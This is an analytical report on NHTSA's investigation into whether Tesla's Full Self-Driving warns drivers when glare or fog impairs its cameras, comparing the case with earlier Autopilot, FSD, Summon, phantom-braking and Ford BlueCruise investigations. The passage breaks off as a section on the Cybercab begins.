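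Law360's *9th Circ. Decertifies Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' False Ad Classes* reported that in October 2026 a federal appeals court decertified a class action by Tesla buyers because they had not proved that they all saw the same statement about the cars' hardware. The buyers have asked the full court to reconsider. The marketing evidence in NHTSA's case has the same weakness, but NHTSA does not have to prove false advertising. The California ruling was about autonomy in general, not glare or fog. The statements matter to NHTSA mainly because they may indicate how much drivers rely on FSD to tell them when it cannot see.

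### Should the driver have slowed down anyway?

Tesla can argue that a driver blinded by the same glare as the cameras should have slowed down, with or without an alert. Careful drivers slow down when they cannot see far enough to stop. In thick fog, anyone looking through the windshield can see the problem, so an alert would add no new information.

The argument is strongest when the driver and the cameras lose sight of the road at the same time, but it fails when only the cameras do, because a driver who can still see has no reason to slow down.

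Even when the driver and the system both lose their view, people using automation may not act as they would when driving themselves. FSD controls the speed, so the driver has to decide to overrule it. The Leeds drivers saw hazards in time but waited longer to act, although they knew the system could not detect hazards. FSD owners have watched their cars handle traffic for months, so they have more reason to wait. NHTSA's earlier Autopilot investigation also found drivers who reacted late or not at all.

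A driver who keeps going at 65 mph while blinded by the sun is at fault, whatever the software does. The warning system may still be defective, because Tesla built it for drivers who have not realized that the cameras are impaired.

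## What NHTSA must do to obtain a recall

NHTSA can order Tesla to recall its cars only if it decides that FSD has a defect and that the defect poses an unreasonable risk to safety. If Tesla refused, the government would have to prove both points in court. Few cases reach court, because the manufacturer usually agrees to a recall or NHTSA closes the investigation for lack of evidence.

The burden falls on NHTSA because US manufacturers certify their own cars. The federal standards don't test whether a driver-assistance system recognizes glare or fog, so Tesla needed no permission to sell FSD, and NHTSA cannot fail the car on a standard test. NHTSA recorded that its audit of the Cybercab's certification likewise began on the day the car entered commercial service. In Europe, a regulator must approve a system like FSD before owners can use it, as the Dutch authority did in April 2026, according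 to *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026).

### From a crash report to a court order

NHTSA's powers come from Chapter 301 of Title 49 of the US Code. Section 30166 lets the agency investigate and demand records. Section 30118 governs decisions that a defect exists, section 30119 governs the notices to owners, and section 30120 governs the remedy. Under the statute and NHTSA's 2020 account of its process, a contested case can go through eight steps:

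1. ODI collects complaints, crash reports and manufacturers' data. It needs no set number of reports to start investigating, according to an archived agency page, *NHTSA's Process for Issuing a Recall*.
2. ODI opens a preliminary evaluation, sends the manufacturer an information request and analyzes the answers.
3. If it needs more evidence, ODI moves to an engineering analysis. It can have NHTSA's Vehicle Research and Test Center test cars, send crash investigators, and ask other manufacturers for comparable data.
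4. If the evidence is sufficient and the manufacturer has not started a recall, ODI can put the case to a panel of NHTSA experts and then send a recall request letter. The manufacturer may refuse.
5. NHTSA issues an initial decision that a safety defect exists, and publishes it.
6. NHTSA holds a public meeting where the manufacturer and anyone else with an interest can present evidence and arguments.
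7. NHTSA makes a final decision. If it still finds a defect, it orders the manufacturer to notify owners and provide a remedy.
8. If the manufacturer does not comply, the Department of Justice can sue in federal court. The judge hears the evidence afresh instead of deferring to NHTSA, and the government has the burden of proof.

EA26002 is at step 3. Most successful investigations end before step 5 with an "influenced recall," NHTSA's term for a recall that a manufacturer makes at the agency's urging.

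The later steps can be very slow. In April 2023, NHTSA asked ARC Automotive, a maker of air bag inflators, for a recall, and the company refused. NHTSA issued an initial decision that September and held a public meeting in October, seven years after it opened the engineering analysis.

### Whether a recall requires an engineering analysis

When NHTSA upgraded the FSD investigation, FOX 13 Seattle's *NHTSA heightens investigation into Tesla's driver-assistance system* (2026), citing Reuters, called an engineering analysis "a requirement before proceeding with a recall." Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* said more cautiously that it "typically precedes a recall."

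A recall does not require an engineering analysis. A manufacturer can recall its cars at any time, and it must report a safety defect to NHTSA within five working days of when it knew or should have known about it. Recalls also far outnumber engineering analyses. NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation opened an average of four engineering analyses a year from 2018 to 2021, according to the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *NHTSA Has Not Fully Established and Applied Its Risk-Based Process* (2023). NHTSA told Congress that it processed 1,073 recalls in 2024.

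Even when NHTSA requests a recall itself, it does not need to complete an engineering analysis first. According to its account of the process, ODI can send a recall request letter based on evidence from either a preliminary evaluation or an engineering analysis. In practice, the engineering analysis, which takes longer, gives the agency a better case against a manufacturer that resists.

Tesla could therefore recall FSD at any time. If it does so later, NHTSA could open a separate investigation, called a timeliness query, into whether Tesla knew or "should have known" of the defect earlier and so reported it late. Tesla began updating the degradation detection system in June 2024, so NHTSA could ask what the company had concluded by then. The update alone does not prove that Tesla knew of a safety defect.

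### The General Motors cases

Section 30102 defines motor vehicle safety as protecting the public from an "unreasonable risk" of crashes, and of death or injury in a crash. It does not specify how many failures make a defect or how many injuries make a risk unreasonable. The federal appeals court in Washington, DC, addressed those questions in three cases against General Motors (GM) in the 1970s.

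The 1975 case concerned wheels that broke on GM pickup trucks. GM blamed owners for overloading the trucks, some of which carried campers. The court held that a vehicle has a defect if a component suffers a "significant number of failures" in normal operation, which includes misuse the manufacturer could reasonably foresee. The number had to be more than trivial, but the court set no particular percentage. Whether it was significant depended on the failure rate, the rate for comparable components, and the part's importance to safety. The government did not have to explain why the wheels broke.

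In 1977, the court considered a steering part, the pitman arm, that could snap on 1959 and 1960 Cadillacs. GM argued that the part usually broke at low speed, such as while parking, when a failure was unlikely to hurt anyone. The court held that a sudden loss of steering was dangerous enough for the government to win without showing many injuries.

The third case, also from 1977, involved carburetors on some mid-1960s GM cars that could leak fuel and start engine fires. The court ruled that a defect with such a dangerous result was related to safety as long as some fires could still be expected. It reasoned that Congress wanted NHTSA to prevent injuries before they happened.

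The government can also lose. In 1988, the same court upheld GM's victory in a case about its 1980 "X-cars." The government had argued that the cars' rear wheels locked too early under braking, causing skids. But any car can skid if the driver brakes hard enough, so reports of skidding did not by themselves prove a defect.

### Nine crashes among 3.2 million cars

Nine crashes among 3,203,754 cars is about one for every 356,000 cars. NHTSA can argue that it should count missing or late warnings instead, because those are the alleged failure. Most of them probably end harmlessly because nothing is in the way or the driver brakes. If NHTSA's test drivers took FSD into low sun 50 times and got no timely warning on 20 of those drives, the agency would have evidence of frequent failures without another crash.

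The cases on steering arms and carburetors help NHTSA argue that the danger is plain. If FSD does not detect a stopped truck and the driver does not know the cameras are impaired, the car can hit the truck at highway speed. Johna Story's death at Rimrock shows how serious such a crash can be, whatever NHTSA concludes about its cause.

The wheel case also weakens the argument that drivers are to blame for not paying attention. GM had to account for foreseeable overloading, and Tesla can foresee that some drivers will look away. NHTSA applied this reasoning to automation in a 2016 enforcement bulletin, which said that a system may pose an unreasonable risk if it does not adequately account for foreseeable situations in which an inattentive driver has to retake control.

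Tesla can reply that nothing in its cars has broken. The wheels, steering arms and carburetors each had a physical failure that everyone could recognize, whereas all cameras and drivers see less in fog. Fog could therefore create the same problem for NHTSA as skidding did in the X-car case. To show a defect, NHTSA would need a standard for what a reasonable system would have detected. Data from other manufacturers' systems or Tesla's own specifications could provide one.

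An FSD driver is also in a better position than the owner of a Cadillac with a snapped steering arm, because the FSD driver can still see the road in many cases and can always brake. NHTSA's summary lists no owner complaints and no field reports from Tesla or its dealers, although drivers often could not know that the software had missed something. If Tesla is right that its update may have affected only three of the nine crashes, better detection might not have changed most of them.

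NHTSA's method of ranking risks supports its concern. Before opening an investigation, ODI rates each hazard green, yellow or red, based on how severe the harm could be, how often the failure happens, and how easily a driver could notice it. The table shows the ratings from ODI's generic example for hazards that can cause severe or fatal injury.

| Frequency level | Driver gets little or no warning | Driver can reasonably notice the problem |
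|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | Yellow | Green |
| 2 | Red | Green |
| 3 | Red | Yellow |
| 4 | Red | Red |
| 5 (highest) | Red | Red |

A missing alert can therefore move a rare hazard from green to red. But ODI uses the matrix to help choose what to investigate, and it would not bind a court. NHTSA has not published its rating for FSD.

Nine crashes would probably be enough for the danger part of the test if the logs show that FSD gave no useful warning. NHTSA would find it harder to prove that the missing warnings were a defect rather than a limitation shared by all comparable systems. Controlled tests would help with that more than a few additional crash reports would.

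### The July request and its penalties

NHTSA is still gathering the evidence it would need. On July 2, 2026, it sent Tesla a letter with 24 requests and an August 12 deadline. Tesla was told to submit whatever it had by then, even if it got more time for the rest. Tesla may withhold privileged documents, such as confidential advice from its lawyers, but it must list each one and explain why the privilege applies.

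Failing to answer fully and on time can cost Tesla as much as $27,874 a day for each violation. The law caps the total for a series of related violations at $139,356,994, which a single violation would take more than 13 years to reach. If NHTSA treated each of the 24 requests as a separate violation, answering none of them could cost Tesla about $669,000 a day and reach the cap in about seven months. The government could also ask a court to order Tesla to answer, which would probably be a bigger threat to a company of its size than the penalties.

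Tesla asked for more time on August 5, the last day on which NHTSA's rules for the request allowed it. The next day, NHTSA extended the deadline for eight requests to September 23:

- photon counting (request 3)
- the "Radar Saves Us" document (4)
- "regressions" and tests of the camera-only system (5)
- details of each crash (9)
- tests and studies related to the alleged defect (10)
- design changes related to the alleged defect (11)
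- how FSD keeps drivers ready to intervene (13)
- changes to reduce false detections and needless braking (16)

The delay applied to much of the most important evidence, including the crash logs and test results. The other 16 answers were still due in August.

### The position in December 2026

As of early December 2026, the August 6 extension appears to be the latest public document in the case. Tesla's answers are not public, and neither NHTSA nor Tesla has announced a further extension, a government test of FSD in poor visibility, a recall request or a recall.

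Tesla may still have met its deadline, because NHTSA can be slow to publish its files. The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General checked 13 preliminary evaluations from 2018 and 2019 and found that 7 lacked at least one document that should have been on the agency's website. In one case, ODI approved an extension in April 2021 but did not complete the memo recording it until four months after the answers were due. Tesla may also have claimed confidentiality for most or all of its answers. It did so for its entire response to an Autopilot request in 2021, according to Carrier Management (2021).

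Another extension would be unsurprising, since NHTSA has granted Tesla four in its separate investigation of FSD cars that ran red lights or drove on the wrong side of the road. Tesla's answers in that investigation were due on January 19, 2026. NHTSA (2026) granted a partial extension on January 15, after Tesla pointed out that about two weeks of its time had overlapped with major holidays. NHTSA granted more time on February 20, March 4 and March 20, the last recorded in its *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026).

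### NHTSA's deadlines and staff

NHTSA aims to finish an engineering analysis within 18 months, which for this one means by about September 18, 2027. The agency is not legally required to meet that date and, judging by its record, may not.

The inspector general examined 27 investigations from 2018 and 2019, when the target for an engineering analysis was 365 days. All but one missed their targets, and the engineering analyses had been open for an average of 1,001 days. Since 11 of the 27 were not yet finished, the final averages may have been higher. If EA26002 took 1,001 days, it would end in mid-December 2028. A smaller sample from 2021 showed some sign of improvement, with its only engineering analysis taking 307 days.

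ODI staff blamed delays in other investigations on limited resources, a surge in correspondence, internal reviews and time spent waiting for manufacturers. The same problems could plausibly slow this investigation, since ODI will have to check Tesla's answers against crash logs, video and several generations of software.

A federal program to reduce staff was shrinking NHTSA from 772 employees at the end of May 2025 to 555, according to Claims Journal's *US Auto Safety Agency Shedding More Than 25% Of Employees* (2025). By May 2026, the agency had 545 employees, 29% fewer than a year earlier, according to the data site USAFacts. NHTSA has not published a figure for ODI alone, so the effect on defect investigators is unclear.

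Jonathan Morrison, then the nominee to lead NHTSA, insisted that the agency would not lose oversight capacity, as Burnett reported in *NHTSA to shed over 25% of workforce under new Trump rules*. Despite the staff cuts, the law firm Foley & Lardner counted more than 30 investigations that NHTSA had opened or upgraded since January 2025, but opening an investigation takes much less work than finishing one.

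The divisions that investigate defects and manage recalls grew from 54 people in 2016 to 88 in 2021, but the number of new investigations stayed almost constant. Losing a few engineers who understand machine learning could therefore hurt this investigation more than one would expect from the overall staff cut. NHTSA could partly make up for the loss by assigning its remaining experts to FSD.

### What a software recall could contain

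In a recall, Tesla would propose the remedy. Section 30120 requires a manufacturer to repair the car, replace it or refund its price, less depreciation. Tesla would file a defect report with its plan, notify owners within 60 days, and report to NHTSA how many cars had received the repair. If the remedy later seemed inadequate, NHTSA could open another investigation, called a recall query.

Tesla could send a software repair over the air, as it does with ordinary updates, but a recall also requires the company to acknowledge a safety defect publicly and account for every affected car. In 2021, NHTSA asked Tesla why it had not issued a recall when it updated Autopilot to better detect emergency vehicles. In its July 2026 letter, the agency asked whether Tesla intends to file a recall for each change related to the alleged defect and, if not, what its technical or legal reasons are.

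Earlier alerts would be the most direct response to the allegation. Tesla could lower the alert threshold, shorten the delay before an alert, or restore the chime and red color of the "FSD Degraded" message. These changes would be inexpensive, but a lower threshold would cause more false alarms, and a louder alert would not help if the software failed to detect the glare. Tesla would also have to retrain the detector on the conditions it misses.

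Lower speeds would protect drivers who respond slowly. If fog keeps FSD from classifying a stopped truck until it is 60 meters away, the car can brake itself to a stop from 57 mph. If the driver has to brake instead, and takes two seconds to react before braking equally hard, the highest safe speed is about 41 mph. A speed limit based on the software's reaction time would be too high whenever the driver had to brake. The car would also need to slow gradually, because the driver behind may not see it well.

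Tesla could restrict where and when FSD works, for example by preventing it from starting in dense fog or being used on roads that head into a low sun. These limits would be safest if the car applied them before visibility was lost, since a sudden handover in glare could create the danger the recall was meant to remove. Drivers would then have to handle the worst conditions themselves, and Tesla would have trouble continuing to claim that FSD works in all of them.

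New hardware would be needed only if software could not make the existing cars reasonably safe. NHTSA has asked for the hardware version in each car, which could let it seek different remedies for older and newer Teslas. Replacing cameras or computers would cost far more than sending an update, and Tesla's plans for older cars are uncertain. *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Tesla did not answer a leading shareholder question about upgrading Hardware 3 on its October 2026 earnings call, while promising unsupervised FSD in customers' cars the following year.

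Tesla can also change FSD before NHTSA reaches a decision. The July letter covers past changes and those planned for the following 120 days, but an engineering analysis can last through many software versions. If a later version gives reliable warnings, the risk may shrink without a recall. NHTSA would still have to establish which cars had that version, whether it worked in glare, fog and dust, and whether Tesla should have reported a defect in the versions it replaced.

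## How earlier driver-assistance investigations ended

NHTSA has finished one engineering analysis of a Tesla driver-assistance system, and it led Tesla to recall about two million cars. In 2026, the agency closed two other Tesla investigations at the preliminary stage without a recall, even though one had reports from nearly 26,000 cars. In these cases, the severity of the harm mattered more than the number of reports.

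### Autopilot and drivers who did not react

NHTSA began investigating Autopilot after Teslas using it hit stopped emergency vehicles. On June 8, 2022, it upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA22002. *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), the NHTSA document that closed the case, describes the alleged defect as Autopilot doing too little to keep drivers engaged.

ODI reviewed 956 crashes reported through August 2023. It set aside 489, for example because another vehicle was at fault, there was too little data, or Autopilot was off. The remaining 467 crashes killed 14 people and injured 54.

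| Type of crash | Crashes | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Frontal | 211 | The Tesla hit something that an attentive driver had time to avoid or at least brake for |
| Low traction | 145 | The Tesla lost its grip, for example on a wet road, and left the roadway |
| Accidental override | 111 | The driver turned off the automatic steering without meaning to, and the car left the roadway |

NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) attributes all 14 deaths and 49 of the injuries to the frontal crashes. ODI counted 75 crashes involving FSD Beta, one of them fatal, separately from the 467 crashes, so the investigation produced a finding about Autopilot, not FSD.

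For 109 of the frontal crashes, ODI had enough data to estimate how long an attentive driver could have seen the hazard before impact.

| Time the hazard was visible | Crashes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 | 17% |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 | 37% |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 | 39% |
| Less than 2 seconds | 8 | 7% |

In 59 of the 109 crashes, the hazard was visible for at least five seconds. A car at 65 mph travels 145 meters in that time, and a driver who takes two seconds to react needs only 118 meters to stop. A driver who was watching the road could therefore usually have avoided the crash.

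ODI also examined how drivers reacted in 135 incidents. In 82% of them, the driver braked less than a second before impact or not at all, and in 78% the driver steered that late or not at all. NHTSA does not report how many of these incidents were among the 109 crashes, so the number of drivers who had five seconds to react and still did nothing cannot be determined from these figures. The figures also cover only crashes and leave out drivers who noticed a hazard and braked in time, so the 82% does not measure how inattentive Autopilot drivers are in general.

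One of the fatal crashes happened in Warrenton, Virginia, in July 2023. A Model Y at highway speed hit the side of a tractor-trailer turning across its path. ODI inspected the car and the scene, and concluded that an attentive driver would have seen the truck in time to avoid it.

ODI would find it harder to repeat this analysis for the visibility crashes, because the analysis relied partly on video from the cars' own cameras to judge what a driver could have seen. If glare washed out the video, it shows what the software received, but the driver may have had a better view. ODI would then need other evidence of the driver's view, such as a reconstruction with the sun at the same angle.

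### A defect finding without a crash rate

NHTSA concluded that Autopilot had a safety defect without relying on a simple comparison of crash rates, which it had good reason not to trust. Tesla mostly received data on crashes in which an air bag or similar device had deployed, and only 18% of police-reported crashes in 2021 involved an air bag deployment. A car also could not send data if it had no cellular connection or the impact had damaged its antenna. NHTSA's investigators found Autopilot crashes that Tesla's system had missed.

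NHTSA looked instead at the circumstances of each crash, including how long the hazard was visible and what the driver and the car did. This precedent helps the agency in the visibility case, where nobody has published the number of miles driven on FSD in glare, fog or dust. But ODI had 467 crashes to examine for a pattern in the earlier investigation, and it has only nine in this one.

NHTSA also compared Autopilot with other manufacturers' Level 2 systems and called Tesla "an industry outlier." In the other systems, lane centering paused when the driver steered by hand and then resumed by itself. Autopilot resisted the driver's steering and then switched its own steering off, which NHTSA thought could discourage drivers from taking part in the driving. The agency objected to the name because "Autopilot" suggests that the driver is not in control, while other companies used words such as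 "assist."

That comparison gave NHTSA a standard, and it would need a similar one in the visibility case. It could find out whether other cars detect poor visibility sooner and warn their drivers more clearly.

### The Autopilot recall and the query that followed

NHTSA presented its concerns to Tesla in meetings that began on October 16, 2023. Tesla filed the recall on December 12, about 18 months after the engineering analysis opened. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023) covers 2,031,220 cars and lists the share with the defect as 100%.

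Tesla said in the notice that it disagreed with NHTSA's findings, according to Electrek's *Tesla Autopilot is again under NHTSA investigation after doubts over recall remedy* (2024). Tesla still stated that Autopilot's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse," and NHTSA wrote that it had reached the same conclusion in its own analysis. Because Tesla filed the recall, no court had to decide whether the evidence proved a defect.

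The remedy was a software update with five parts, which NHTSA listed in NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024):

- an option to start Autopilot with a single pull of the stalk, so that an accidental steering override also turns off the cruise control and the car slows noticeably
- stricter attention checks near traffic lights and stop signs away from highways
- closer monitoring just after the driver turns Autopilot on
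- a one-week suspension for drivers who repeatedly ignore warnings
- larger warning text, placed higher on the center screen in the Model 3 and Model Y

By the end of 2025, Tesla had used the update to remedy 2,007,492 cars, or 98.8% of those recalled, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). A recall that required visits to a repair shop would probably remedy a smaller share.

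NHTSA was less sure that the update worked, and on April 25, 2024, the day it closed EA22002, it opened a recall query, RQ24009, to examine it. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) lists 20 crashes in cars that had the update, with no reported injuries. Nine were frontal, six involved low traction and five followed an accidental override, so all three types of crash had continued.

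To find out whether the remedy worked, NHTSA asked Tesla for weekly mileage on Autopilot with and without the update. The count of twenty crashes in about four months was not enough to conclude that the remedy had failed, because it could have prevented many others.

NHTSA also had concerns that did not depend on crash counts. The update left the single-pull option off by default in cars already on the road, and drivers could switch it on or off while driving. When NHTSA's test center covered the cabin camera, it found no difference in when the warnings began before and after the update. Tesla had also changed the sensitivity of the extra monitoring and released separate updates, not included in the recall, to reduce crashes from hydroplaning and in turn lanes.

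NHTSA does not appear to have announced a result by early December 2026, more than two and a half years after it opened the query. The query excludes FSD, so its result would not directly show how well FSD's warnings work, but the query is still a reason for NHTSA to test any visibility remedy before accepting it. For example, if Tesla added a louder glare alert but let drivers turn it off, the update could reach 99% of cars and still leave many drivers without the alert.

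### The FSD Beta recall

Tesla recalled FSD itself in February 2023, after a much faster process. The recall covered 362,758 cars (Krisher, 2023, *Tesla recalls all 362,758 vehicles with Full Self-Driving Beta*). According to NHTSA (2024), the software could drive straight through an intersection from a turn-only lane, enter an intersection with a stop sign without fully stopping, or enter on a steady yellow light without due caution. It could also respond too little to changes in the speed limit.

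NHTSA raised these behaviors with Tesla on January 25, 2023, during regular discussions about Autopilot and FSD Beta, and asked for a recall, according to Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-085*. The two sides then met several times. Tesla disagreed with the agency but agreed to a recall "out of an abundance of caution," ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International reported. The recall became public on February 16.

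The type of fault probably sped up the process, because rolling through a stop sign plainly breaks a traffic law. NHTSA has no comparable rule for how soon a car must recognize glare.

Tesla began sending out the remedy on March 6, 2023, in FSD Beta version 11.3.1, according to its *Update Vehicle Firmware to Improve Certain FSD Beta Driving Operations*. One change removed the option to exceed the speed limit by a fixed number of miles per hour and left only a percentage setting. Another addressed some cases in which the car went straight from a turn lane. Tesla wrote that FSD would now treat this maneuver as a lane change and use the turn signal to alert other drivers, so the update did not rule the maneuver out.

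### Traffic violations after the recall

Some of the same behavior came up again in PE25012, a preliminary evaluation that NHTSA opened on October 7, 2025, to investigate whether FSD commits traffic violations without giving the driver enough time to intervene. It covers an estimated 2,882,566 cars. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) lists 58 incidents, none of them fatal, including 14 crashes that injured 23 people.

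Most of the reports concerned red lights or opposing lanes. ODI also had four crash reports, six complaints and one media report of cars that went straight from a turn-only lane or turned from a lane meant for going straight. The 2023 recall covered going straight from a turn-only lane. The new reports suggest that fixing this fault in one version of FSD may not keep it out of later ones. They do not prove that the 2023 update failed when it came out, because Tesla has released many versions since then.

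Several incidents happened at the same intersection in Joppa, Maryland, so ODI thought the problem might be repeatable. NHTSA understands that Tesla has since taken action there. When a failure is repeatable, investigators can send a car to the same place and watch what it does. They can also plan tests in low sun, because the sun's position is predictable for a given place, date and time, although they can't predict clouds or dirt on the glass.

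The latest official count, from December 3, 2025, is 80. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) cites 62 complaints, 14 reports under the Standing General Order and four media reports. Electrek (2026) described this as a 60% increase, but a rise from 58 to 80 is 38%.

NHTSA asked Tesla whether an attentive driver could have intervened in each crash and requested a timeline starting 30 seconds before the first violation. When Tesla requested the first of its four extensions, it said its keyword searches had returned many records unrelated to violations. It could check about 300 records a day by hand and had 8,313 left, according to Asianet Newsable. At that rate, the rest would take about 28 days.

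In March, Tesla asked for six more weeks to compile its tests and design changes, according to NHTSA (2026). Under the last extension, Tesla could deliver crash data and explanations in stages, finishing by April 17. No later extension or outcome appears to be public, and the eight-month target for a preliminary evaluation passed in June.

The case could become more serious if ODI links it to a death. Lambert (2026) reported in *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man* that a Model 3 with driver assistance engaged had killed 82-year-old Stephen Field in Buena Vista, New Jersey. Public records do not show whether the car was using FSD or Autopilot, and NHTSA has not said whether the crash is part of PE25012.

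### Remote parking with blocked cameras

The investigation into Actually Smart Summon, which involved the technical fault most similar to the one in the visibility case, ended without a recall. The feature lets an owner use a phone app to move a nearby empty car through a parking lot. ODI opened a preliminary evaluation, PE24033, on January 6, 2025, covering an estimated 2,585,000 cars.

ODI counted 159 incidents, including 97 crashes, according to NHTSA's *Actually Smart Summon sessions resulting in low-speed impacts* (2026). None caused an injury, and almost all the damage was minor. The cars most often hit parking gates, short posts or other parked cars. Owners had used Actually Smart Summon in millions of sessions, and a fraction of 1% led to an incident.

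In two crashes, snow partly or fully covered the forward-facing cameras. The software did not detect the blockage, and each car hit an empty parked car. Neither owner stopped the car, even though the app showed the blocked view, which gave them more information than an FSD driver has in glare.

On January 15, nine days after the investigation opened, Tesla released two updates to improve detection of blocked cameras. It released two more that month to reduce missed blockages from snow or condensation. Updates in February and November improved detection of gates and other objects. NHTSA confirmed that owners of the affected cars had received all six updates and closed the case on April 3, 2026, citing the small number of incidents and their low severity.

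NHTSA's closing summary does not give figures for missed blockages before and after the updates, so readers cannot tell how much the updates helped. Snow on a camera is easier to detect than glare, so an update that handles snow in a parking lot may not help a car that turns into low sun at 65 mph.

NHTSA also knew when Tesla had released these updates and which cars had them. It did not have that information about the June 2024 visibility update when it opened EA26002. Tesla could now supply it, but would also have to show that the update works.

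### Unexpected braking and the loss of radar

NHTSA received far more reports about unexpected, or "phantom", braking than about any other problem discussed here. On February 16, 2022, it opened PE22002, a preliminary evaluation of 695,000 Model 3 and Model Y cars from the 2021 and 2022 model years. Tesla and ODI eventually had reports about 25,900 individual cars, or about one in 27, according to NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), but ODI found no crashes.

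A typical complaint described a car on a highway slowing by 10 to 20 mph over one to three seconds, with nothing ahead of it. Many drivers mentioned sunshine and shadows on the road. Drivers usually pressed the accelerator to override the braking, and the cars stayed in their lanes and did not stop.

ODI found that some of Tesla's complaint and field data matched the timing of the mid-2021 switch from radar and cameras to cameras alone. This supports the view that the switch contributed to the problem, though other software changes could have come at about the same time. ODI also saw complaints rise around public events, such as the opening of the investigation and related news coverage.

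In February and March 2022, Tesla released two updates aimed at the braking. ODI later recorded 45 incidents in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. Tesla did not bring back radar in these cars, so if the drop in reports reflects a real improvement, software changes alone were enough to reduce the false alarms. Some owners may have become used to the problem and stopped reporting it.

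NHTSA dated the closure June 29, 2026, more than four years after it opened the case, and cited "a low demonstrated hazard to drivers." In its July letter three days later, NHTSA raised the possibility that Tesla had reduced phantom braking by making FSD miss more cases of poor visibility. If so, the reduction would be less reassuring.

In the visibility case, Tesla cannot cite falling complaints in the same way, because drivers seldom notice when a glare alert is missing. It would need test results or data from its cars to show that the warnings had improved.

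In both closing documents, NHTSA wrote that ending its investigation of Tesla did not rule out a safety defect, and it reserved the right to act later.

### Ford's BlueCruise

NHTSA also moved to an engineering analysis of Ford's BlueCruise after only a few crashes. BlueCruise is a hands-free Level 2 system that works only on certain roads. ODI opened a preliminary evaluation in April 2024 after two fatal crashes and upgraded it to an engineering analysis, EA25001, on January 17, 2025. The case covers 129,222 Mustang Mach-Es from model years 2021 to 2024. NHTSA's *Collisions Involving Ford BlueCruise* (2025) lists four crashes, three deaths and two injuries.

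In both fatal crashes, a Mach-E going more than 70 mph at night hit a stationary vehicle. Neither the driver nor the car braked. Ford's cars have radar as well as cameras, but Ford had designed the adaptive cruise control not to respond to stationary objects when the car was going 62 mph or more, to avoid false detections at long distances. The Mach-Es therefore had the same difficulty with stopped cars that Teslas had before 2021, despite their radar.

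ODI also reviewed 2,004 non-crash reports from BlueCruise cars and Fords with a related system. In some, drivers said they had to brake hard because the car had not slowed for a stopped or slow vehicle, which gave ODI evidence of the problem beyond the crashes. ODI's summary of the Tesla visibility investigation lists no equivalent reports from drivers.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency that investigates accidents but cannot order recalls, examined the two fatal crashes separately. It concluded that both drivers had relied too much on the system (NTSB, 2026). Ford's driver monitoring missed some glances away from the road and could not distinguish a driver watching the road from one looking at a phone held in the same line of sight. The NTSB also found that more recent versions of BlueCruise would not have prevented the crashes, according to AutoGuide's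 *Fatal Ford BlueCruise Crashes Caused By System's Glaring Limitations*.

The NTSB called for stronger federal standards and for Level 2 cars to record crash data. No federal rule requires them to keep this data, so a manufacturer may not have the information it needs to report a crash.

In June 2025, NHTSA sent Ford another set of questions, *Information Request ID EA25001-01* (2025), which still cited four crashes. NHTSA does not appear to have announced a recall or closed the case by early December 2026, although the 18-month target passed in July.

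### What separated recall from closure

The table compares NHTSA's formal investigations, so it leaves out the FSD Beta recall, which came from regular discussions between NHTSA and Tesla. The figures for traffic violations date from the opening of the case.

| Investigation | Stage | Cars | Crashes | Deaths | Announced result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autopilot | Engineering analysis | 2,031,220 | 467 | 14 | Recall, then a query about the remedy |
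| BlueCruise | Engineering analysis | 129,222 | 4 | 3 | None |
| FSD in poor visibility | Engineering analysis | 3,203,754 | 9 | 1 | None |
| FSD traffic violations | Preliminary evaluation | 2,882,566 | 14 | 0 | None |
| Remote parking | Preliminary evaluation | 2,585,000 | 97 | 0 | Closed after updates |
| Unexpected braking | Preliminary evaluation | 695,000 | 0 | 0 | Closed |

The investigations differed most clearly in the severity of the crashes. All three that reached an engineering analysis involved deaths, while neither of the two that NHTSA closed involved an injury. The number of crashes is a poorer guide to the outcome, because the remote-parking investigation covered more than ten times as many as the visibility investigation.

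The visibility case is similar in severity to the Autopilot and BlueCruise cases, but its crash count is much closer to BlueCruise's than to Autopilot's. BlueCruise had about one crash for every 32,000 cars, compared with one for every 356,000 in the visibility case. Tesla's incomplete records may explain some of that gap, and the visibility count also includes only crashes in particular conditions.

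Updates seem to have helped Tesla when the remaining risk was low. Reports of phantom braking fell after the 2022 updates, and NHTSA accepted the six parking updates without a recall. But in the Autopilot case, NHTSA wanted a recall and later questioned updates that Tesla had not included in the recall. If Tesla could show that newer versions of FSD reliably detect glare and fog, the visibility case would look more like the parking case. NHTSA could still ask for a recall to deal with cars running older versions.

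The Autopilot case, like the visibility case, also focused on the driver. NHTSA found that Autopilot's warnings did not keep drivers' attention on hazards they could see. In the visibility case, it suspects that FSD does not warn drivers about a problem they may be unable to see. That would make it harder to excuse a missing warning by blaming the driver. It would also make the missing warning harder to prove, because investigators have to establish what both the driver and the cameras could see.

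These cases are too few to estimate the odds of a recall. Only one of the three engineering analyses has finished. It ended in a recall, which is statistically compatible with a true recall probability anywhere from 2.5% to 100%. The cases are also not a random sample, and they involve different faults and amounts of evidence. NHTSA had more staff when it pressed Tesla over Autopilot than it has now.

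## Tesla's car without a steering wheel or pedals

The Cybercab is a two-seat electric car that Tesla built to drive itself. It has no permanently attached steering wheel, pedals or mirrors, so nobody on board can take over if its cameras lose their view. EA26002 does not cover the Cybercab, but a car without a driver depends even more on the ability NHTSA is investigating.

### The car and the service

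The Cybercab has a single 219-horsepower motor driving the front wheels, weighs less than 3,200 pounds and can travel more than 300 miles on a charge, according to EVXL's *Tesla Cybercab Clears EPA Certification With 219 HP, Front-Wheel Drive* (2026). Tesla (2026) announced in its second-quarter report that production had begun. Tencent News reported that by October Tesla's Texas factory could build more than 125,000 Cybercabs a year, though NHTSA estimated in September that there were only about 1,000 certified cars.

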